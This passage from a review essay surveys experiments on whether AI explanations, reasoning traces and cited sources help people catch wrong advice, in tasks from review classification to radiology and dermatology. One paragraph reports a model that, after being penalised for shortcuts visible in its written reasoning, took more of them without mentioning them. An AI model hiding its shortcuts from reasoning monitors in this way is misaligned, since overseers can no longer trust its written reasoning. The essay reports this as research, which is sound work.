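| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
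| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to synergy, and neither did a confidence figure. This points in the same direction as Haag's analysis but is weaker evidence about explanations. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while this analysis partly compares different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems.

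Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen and an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted all of its answers. The reason may be that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

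AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so more reviewers are probably now less accurate than the AI. But these averages mostly weight every error equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth keeping even if overall accuracy falls.

### Beer reviews and law-school questions

If an AI system is much better than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their scores. In one earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate and the AI was 87% accurate. People given the AI's advice with explanations reached 75%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in multiple studies and designed an experiment to avoid it by choosing cases where the AI was about as accurate as people.

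They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 who passed a screening test completed each version of the experiment. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI judged 84% of these correctly. Others answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the AI answered 65% of these correctly. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation for reviews was usually LIME's highlighting of the most influential words, and for the LSAT it was a written argument of one or two sentences.

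Participants found out after each case whether they had been right. For reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. They would have missed the bonus if they had accepted all the AI's answers, so they had a reason to look for its mistakes.

This time people and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighting. None of the explanations significantly improved scores on any task compared with showing just the answer and confidence.

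Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose, for example, that an explanation adds 2 percentage points in the first case and costs 10 in the second. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the net gain is

0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.1 percentage points.

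Book reviews were an exception, because highlighting made people somewhat better at overruling the AI's mistakes on them. Most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and 30% of the participants who judged book reviews and whose comments the researchers analysed said they mostly ignored the AI. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors early on and became wary.

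Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked convincing phrases by hand, and people did no better with these than with LIME's. For the LSAT, a researcher shortened the explanations in a preparation book and wrote equally supportive arguments for the wrong options. Whenever the AI chose a wrong option, participants therefore read a competent argument for it, and such an argument does little to help a reviewer tell good advice from bad.

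The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked version of this display rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure.

### Three answers to the same puzzle

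*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of AI advice and of its explanation separately in the same people. In the study, 27 master's students worked on abstract visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. They rated their confidence each time. The explanation was either a heat map or a few lines of reasoning written by a language model. Students earned money for each correct answer.

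| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

So the students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. Their confidence rose slightly once they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. The explanation didn't help them catch the AI's errors either. In an analysis of 206 cases, students were right about 34% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%, a change that could be due to chance.

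With only 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Students had also answered twice before they read the explanation, and it may have had less effect because they didn't want to change their minds again. A second experiment avoided this by showing 100 students a single screen. Accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer, whether the answer came alone or with written reasoning, a heat map or probabilities. The differences among the four kinds of help were not significant, though each group had only 20 people. A third experiment, on LSAT questions, did find a benefit from a language model's explanations.

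### Crowd workers, short sessions and a chosen error rate

The main strength of most of these experiments is random assignment. If two groups see the same cases and advice, but only one sees explanations, any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from the explanations. It is harder to know whether a radiologist or loan officer would respond the same way. In the experiment with beer and book reviews, participants spent 13 minutes on average, had no responsibility for the outcome, and had little time to learn what the highlighting meant or when it was misleading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, suggests that explanations help more when participants learn the right answers. Bansal's participants did learn them, but explanations still did not help them significantly.

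Reviewers also do more than choose from a fixed list. Haag left out tasks with numerical answers, such as estimating the price of an apartment, and measured only accuracy. Some of Bansal's participants said the highlighting helped them read reviews faster. An explanation that saved time without reducing accuracy could be worthwhile, but Haag's average would not include the time saved.

An explanation can appear to help or harm depending on which cases the experimenter chooses. The imaginary explanation that adds 2 percentage points when the AI is right and subtracts 10 when it is wrong would raise people's accuracy by 1.4 points if the AI were 95% accurate. At 60%, the rate Cohen and colleagues chose for their second and third experiments, it would lower accuracy by 2.8 points. Researchers have good reason to include many AI errors, since otherwise they would learn little about how people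 handle them. But a hospital can't apply the overall result to its own system without adjusting for how often that system errs, and for that it would need separate results for right and wrong advice.

### Could an ideal participant have done better?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments don't give participants enough information to decide well. An experiment passes their test if an ideal participant, who reads the screen perfectly and calculates without error, could work out the best choice. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, and 39 of these drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 passed the test in at least one version of the experiment.

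The best choice can turn out wrong. In one example, participants decide whether to book flights that may be late. Booking a punctual flight earns $0.50 and booking a late one costs $1. Turning down a punctual flight costs $0.50 and turning down a late one earns $0.80. With these payments, an ideal participant would turn down any flight with more than a 36% chance of being late. Turning down a flight with a 40% chance is therefore the best choice, even though six out of ten such flights will leave on time on average. A researcher who scored participants by outcomes would count those six decisions as mistakes.

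Hullman and colleagues then imagine a typical experiment on explanations, in which participants lose a flat $0.50 for each wrong decision. Participants see an AI's predictions about delays for 20 flights and learn that it is right 80% of the time. Some also see LIME's explanations, and these people follow wrong predictions more often. The imagined researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, but they never told participants how common delays are. The screen also shows "the model's confidence" without making clear which event this probability refers to.

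Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of delay is right 80% of the time, and an ideal participant should follow it. If only one flight in ten is late, the same prediction is right 31% of the time (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)), and an ideal participant should ignore it. Real participants have to guess how common delays are, so following a wrong prediction doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

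This criticism weakens claims about why people err more than it weakens the averages in Haag's analysis. If two groups lack the same information and the one given explanations makes more correct decisions, the difference can come from the explanations. But the average benefit might be larger if participants had the information they needed to use the explanations. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how their decisions will be scored, giving them the base rates or a set of solved examples, and comparing their results with the best score anyone could achieve using the information on the screen.

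The criticism also applies to simple counts of over-reliance. Suppose a reviewer knows that a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 but has no way to tell which. The reviewer's best policy is to accept all 100 recommendations, but a researcher would then count the 20 wrong ones as over-reliance. To blame the reviewer's judgement for those errors, the researcher has to show that something in the case or on the screen could have revealed them.

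## Does it help to show a language model's written reasoning?

Most of the explanations in those averages were highlighted words, bar charts or similar past cases. A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary sentences, and a reviewer may see one of three kinds of text:

- the raw reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers;
- a summary of the trace, which may come from a different model;
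- a justification, which a model writes once the answer exists, in order to argue for it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw traces. Users of DeepSeek R1 can read the whole trace.

### What the text can leave out

Any of these texts may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A model uses its trace to reach an answer, but it can also rely on calculations that the trace doesn't show. A summary can leave out the step that mattered. A justification may come from a model that had no part in the decision. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one DeepSeek model answered the questions and another wrote the arguments for those answers.

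In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that during one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the text of a model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

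Palod and colleagues also cite research in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to that of the answer. So a reviewer can't be sure whether an answer is right just by checking its trace for mistakes.

Written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still be useful if it contains something to check. If a model recommends a drug and writes that "the patient's cholesterol is above target", a doctor can look up the test result, whether or not it produced the recommendation. The trials therefore test whether people who read such reasoning make better decisions.

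### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as either a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

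| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Accuracy of the AI's main diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Right diagnosis with a right explanation: followed | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation: followed | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). The gains from the other two formats over no AI could be due to chance.

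However, the formats differed in the quality of the advice as well as in the explanation. Asking a language model to work in steps often improves its answer. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and signs of cancer elsewhere. The step-by-step version correctly named a melanoma that had started in the eye, while the list did not include melanoma. Radiologists who saw the reasoning in this case therefore started from a better diagnosis, whether or not the reasoning itself helped them.

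The written reasoning gave the right answer in 16 of the 20 cases (80%), the short answer in 15, and the first item on the list in 13. One extra right answer can add at most 5 points to a group's average, so it can't explain the whole 7.2-point lead over the short answer. Three extra right answers could explain all of the lead over the list, although the right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases.

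Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct decision were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. Second, they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and reasoning had no significant advantage. The second comparison removes the difference more directly, but it leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most, and the scores were so high that no format could have done much better.

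The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's errors. The last row of the table supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether the diagnoses came with step-by-step reasoning or hardly any explanation. They also don't seem to have checked the steps closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94.0% if the reasoning contained errors.

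The list often misled the radiologists. The researchers suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so a doctor stops thinking of others. Step-by-step reasoning supports one diagnosis and may leave the doctor freer to look for alternatives. The radiologists did not notice the difference and rated all the formats about equally helpful.

### Better with right advice, worse with wrong

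In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues kept the AI's advice equally accurate with and without explanations. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students chose drugs for 15 patients from five options. Students first divided 100 points among the options according to how likely they thought each was to be right, then did so again after seeing GPT-4o's advice. They earned more for accurate estimates. The AI was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions on their own.

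Some students saw only a recommendation, while others also saw a paragraph of reasoning. For a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack, for example, the paragraph went through his blood results, explained why a statin should come first and described another drug as a possible addition. A student could check each result against the case, but still needed to know which drug takes priority.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The overall effect was

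0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points.

The students did better with explanations on average, but worse when the AI was wrong and they most needed to disagree with it. In those cases, explanations also made them 4.6 points more certain of their answers.

Khanna and colleagues measured how much weight students gave the advice by calculating how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each change of mind. Students who saw explanations treated correct advice as if it came from an AI that was 88% accurate, and wrong advice as if it came from one that was 79% accurate. They were somewhat more sceptical of wrong advice, but still trusted it too much, because the AI was only 73% accurate.

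Half the students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among these students and by 3.1 points among the others. The researchers suggest that the probabilities left students unsure, and that the explanation then persuaded them to choose the wrong drug.

Explanations helped least among capable students who were unsure of themselves. These students gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, a small net loss at the AI's actual accuracy. Weaker students who were sure of their answers gained the most, probably because they had more mistakes to correct and would not have changed their minds without an explanation. These figures are less certain than the main result because each group is only a fraction of the 257 students.

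Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively the explanations were written. They asked 320 people recruited online to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income, or whether a pupil would pass a course, from a table of facts about the person. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

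Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate. People who saw explanations followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive texts seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

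In this experiment, the written explanation added little for a careful reader. Everyone could already see how much a pupil studied and how educated the parents were. The explanation could only repeat some of these facts, with the claim that they mattered.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A justification argues for whatever answer the model gave. Palod and colleagues tested an alternative in which a model also argues against the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Such graduates know the vocabulary but mostly can't solve the problems, so they had to depend on the text. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

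| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted answers at random would have a rate of 50%.

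People shown full traces and people shown two-sided arguments made equally many correct judgements. Compared with people who saw neither, those shown full traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those shown two-sided arguments accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones.

Whether full traces or two-sided arguments work better depends on how often the AI errs. In the experiment, it was wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with full traces, 66% with two-sided arguments and 59% with neither. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, they would judge 56% correctly with two-sided arguments and 52% with full traces.

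The paper's summary describes traces and justifications as "persuasive but not informative", and says they make people accept answers whether right or wrong. That fits the justifications, which raised acceptance of both, but not the full traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The paper also says that traces and justifications increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but in its own figures the answer-only group had the highest false trust. In a footnote, the researchers attribute this to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, although they had recruited every group in the same way, for the same limited knowledge.

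The trial was too small to establish any of these differences. Each group had only 25 people, who made 200 judgements between them. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of nearly 10 points in correct judgements, and the largest gap was 6.6. The two-sided format is promising but needs a much larger trial.

After each problem, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated justifications helpful in 83% of cases and full traces in 57%, although only the trace comes from the process that produced the answer. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Yet their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). A confusing trace may therefore have been a useful warning, which a summary or a polished justification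 could remove by making every answer read equally well.

### Finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether people can find errors in a model's written reasoning. The study asked 50 people to say which step was wrong, if any, in GPT-5's solutions, which came in six formats. Some of the solutions contained a single planted error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise.

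| Format | Preferred overall | Correct reasoning flagged as wrong | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

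Plain steps did best on both counts. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, produced more than twice as many false alarms, and people located only 57% of its errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the format that best helped them to locate errors, but it had the highest false-alarm rate. (The remaining 10% had no preference.)

Each participant saw each format once in this task, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 answers. Also, only the smaller-problems and template formats had planted errors in questions about facts, while the errors in the other formats were all in arithmetic and logic puzzles. Plain steps and the plan format are safer to compare with each other, and the gap between them is large, perhaps because the plan gave people a second thing to check.

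Arithmetic is unusually easy to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used moral judgements, which readers can't check in the same way. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

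People said yes for 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, but only 39% of the omissions. They also said yes for 15.5% of the sound explanations, so their real success with omissions was lower than 39% suggests. An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong, so the reader has to know what should have been there.

Omissions were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models. Having another model check the reasoning may not solve the problem, because the models they tested as checkers found contradictions and inventions quite reliably but often missed omissions too.

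Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" also reduced the odds of readers reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. A reader with a 50% chance of reporting an error under neutral wording would have about a 38% chance under confident wording. The confident phrases made no measurable difference to how much people said they trusted the system.

These participants had at least been asked directly about errors, but a reviewer with a queue of cases must first decide whether to look for them.

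### Showing the sources

A system can show reviewers the documents behind an argument instead of asking them to find fault with it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers listed sources, even though they opened the links only 22% to 28% of the time. But the experimenters had chosen accurate sources. A system that finds its own sources may pick documents that support its mistakes.

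Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the advice. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study. They showed 208 people eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and people could open two documents it had used. One group saw only this, a second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

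Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. They told right verdicts from wrong ones better than participants in most of the experiments above. The experiment can't show whether the documents helped, because every group could open them. The system's certainty also influenced participants, who used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

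The explanations did make participants much less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% in the groups with explanations, compared with 83% without one). Participants seem to have used the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. This saves time if the explanation represents the documents correctly, but someone who reads only the explanation can't check whether it does.

In a pilot study, the researchers asked people only whether each claim was true. Participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit of five minutes per claim. These changes made the experiment a better test of reliance on AI. The pilot also suggests that, for a short text that anyone can understand, people may not use the AI's verdict at all if they have the evidence and enough time.

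Many participants complained that the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some looked for other signs of quality and gave more credit to documents with statistics. People might therefore trust a system more than they should if it always found a document with statistics.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when doctors judge the sources themselves. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They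 corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Nobody saw CORA's answer without its sources, so the rise in accuracy shows the value of the whole system. The effect of the sources is visible only in how physicians behaved when they and CORA disagreed:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 121 cases | 50 cases |
| Physician switched to the right answer | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
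| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 23 cases | 25 cases |
| Physician kept the right answer | 8 (35%) | 23 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues call the fall from 92% to 35% a key safety risk. Physicians defended the right answer much less often when the cited passage seemed to support a wrong one. However, the physicians themselves rated whether the passage supported the answer, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support in the passage, even though the instructions asked for separate judgements. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

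Nonetheless, when physicians disagreed with CORA, it was more often right if they saw support for its answer. It was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where they saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where they saw none. Over all 219 disagreements, the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141. They would have had 171 if they had switched to CORA's answer every time, though they did not know in advance how accurate it was. Under-reliance therefore led to more errors than over-reliance did, but the comparison would look different if the few wrong switches did far more harm than the missed corrections.

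A citation has to support the particular claim it accompanies, which is hard to check when a whole paragraph cites a list of guidelines. Atomic fact-checking splits a recommendation into separate claims and links each one to the passage that should support it. For example, "operate, then give chemotherapy" contains two claims that a doctor can check one at a time. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for medical questions.

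Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, tested the format on 356 clinicians. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, they report that the share expressing trust in cancer treatment advice rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, while more conventional ways of showing where advice came from had smaller effects. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) also found that references within the text, with previews of the sources, raised clinicians' ratings of how much they trusted a urology chatbot's answers and how easily they could verify them.

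Both trials measured ratings, so they don't show whether clinicians rejected more of the wrong advice. Claim-by-claim checking could well help them do so, since a clinician can reject one unsupported claim without dismissing the whole answer. But it would not reveal an omission, such as a treatment the recommendation never mentions.

### What could reconcile the results

Written reasoning may mainly make people more willing to accept an answer, which would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Its effect on accuracy would then depend on how often the answer is right. Based on the gains Khanna and colleagues measured when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong, explanations would raise accuracy on average if the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. At 70%, roughly the rate in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the expected gain would be 3 percentage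 points. That experiment had 80 people in each explanation group and could easily have missed a gain of that size, so its finding of no change is compatible with the students' small improvement.

This doesn't explain the radiologists' results. They followed correct diagnoses about as often with a short answer as with step-by-step reasoning, at least when the explanation was correct. Some of their improvement must come from the better advice the model gave when it reasoned in steps. How much is unclear, but a simple experiment could measure it. The model would reason in steps, and researchers would show some radiologists the reasoning and others only the conclusion. If both groups did equally well, a hospital should ask its AI system to reason in steps but need not show radiologists the reasoning.

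Another possibility is that reasoning helps people who are able to check it. A radiologist can compare a step with the scan, and a law-school logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, but nobody can verify that long study hours will get a particular pupil through a course. This may be why the language model's explanations helped with the logic questions in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. If so, people should reject more wrong advice when they see the reasoning, but there is little sign that they do. Radiologists accepted wrong answers almost equally often with and without step-by-step reasoning, as did high-school graduates with and without full traces. Medical students made worse decisions with explanations when the AI was wrong. The only clear sign that people rejected more wrong advice came from the format with arguments against the answer, in a group of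 25 people.

The models in these decision trials were also weaker than current ones. If a newer model were right 95% of the time and explanations had the same effects as they did on the medical students, the average gain would rise from 3.3 to 5.7 points. But the effects may change, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot and its arguments for them can be more persuasive.

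## What happens when professionals use explained AI in their own work?

Most participants in experiments on explanations were volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Doctors, fraud analysts and judges know their tasks, often have information that the AI system lacks, and have to answer for their mistakes. But explanations do not reliably help them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

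### Four displays for skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports separate online experiments with the public and with doctors. In the first, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs of skin as showing a harmless mole or a melanoma. The AI system diagnosed ten of the 12 correctly. One group saw its diagnosis with a confidence figure. The other groups saw the diagnosis with a heat map, three similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points from the language model GPT-4V.

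The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons, so its text justified a diagnosis it had no part in making. The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy compared with working alone, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
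| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, quotes the gain of about 13% and the loss of about 21% for the text. Both figures use unaided accuracy as the baseline, so they combine the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation. Compared with the diagnosis and confidence alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. With ten right answers for every two wrong ones, the net effect was

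(10 × 4.8 − 2 × 6.5) / 12 = 2.9 percentage points.

If these effects stayed the same, the text would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But the overall differences between the displays could be due to chance, and the extra loss from the text when the AI was wrong was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

People had trouble judging the text. When the AI was right, they benefited from the text even if dermatologists had rated it as inaccurate or uninformative. In one case, the AI misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the text pointed out that one half did not match the other. The experiment's tutorial had taught people to look for signs like this, and a beginner could hardly know that harmless moles sometimes show them too.

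### Were the doctors really harder to mislead?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They saw photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. Working alone, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with just the diagnosis and confidence (about 26 points) and smallest with the text (about 18), though this difference could be due to chance.

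When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy barely changed with any display. Zewe concludes in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the clinicians caught the AI's errors. But doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If the AI leads a doctor to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, the doctor's score stays the same.

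The doctors also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about four cases out of five, but with its help the doctors put the right disease first in only about a third. The right disease was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so many doctors probably listed the AI's answer second or third. Other trials have found a similar gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

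A better test of whether experience protects people compares the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were correct in some of the cases the AI got right and in none of the cases it got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, students were about 7 percentage points more likely than doctors to fit this description. But the measure partly reflects skill, because the AI was wrong in only two or three of each person's cases, and someone who ignored it and found those cases too hard would also count as deferential.

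The doctors' experience also protected them less when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. They then deferred to it more often, especially when it came with the text.

According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues reported in 2023 that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not gain significantly. Both results make sense if novices rely more on the explanations they get, because they then gain more from right advice and lose more from wrong advice. Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. If so, a hospital should be most careful about showing persuasive explanations to its least experienced staff, even if those staff seem to benefit most on average.

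### Planted errors

Researchers can set reviewers a harder test by building errors into the advice. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, which *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites as evidence of uncritical acceptance. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, but *AI Consilium* notes that these did not remove the effect.

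A heat map ought to be most useful when a model is biased, since it may highlight something irrelevant. But unlike the students who found out that a classifier was using snow to identify wolves, a doctor sees only one patient's heat map and may not know whether a highlighted area of a scan is relevant.

Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician reports that the second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

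This shows that the quality of the advice affected trained physicians. However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the lower score could partly reflect the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. The trial also did not compare physicians with and without the training, so the training may still have helped.

An AI system can also reinforce a mistake the professional has already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, the pathologist became more attached to that estimate, an effect the researchers call "false confirmation". The usual measures of reliance don't capture this effect because they exclude cases where the person and the system agree from the start.

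### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

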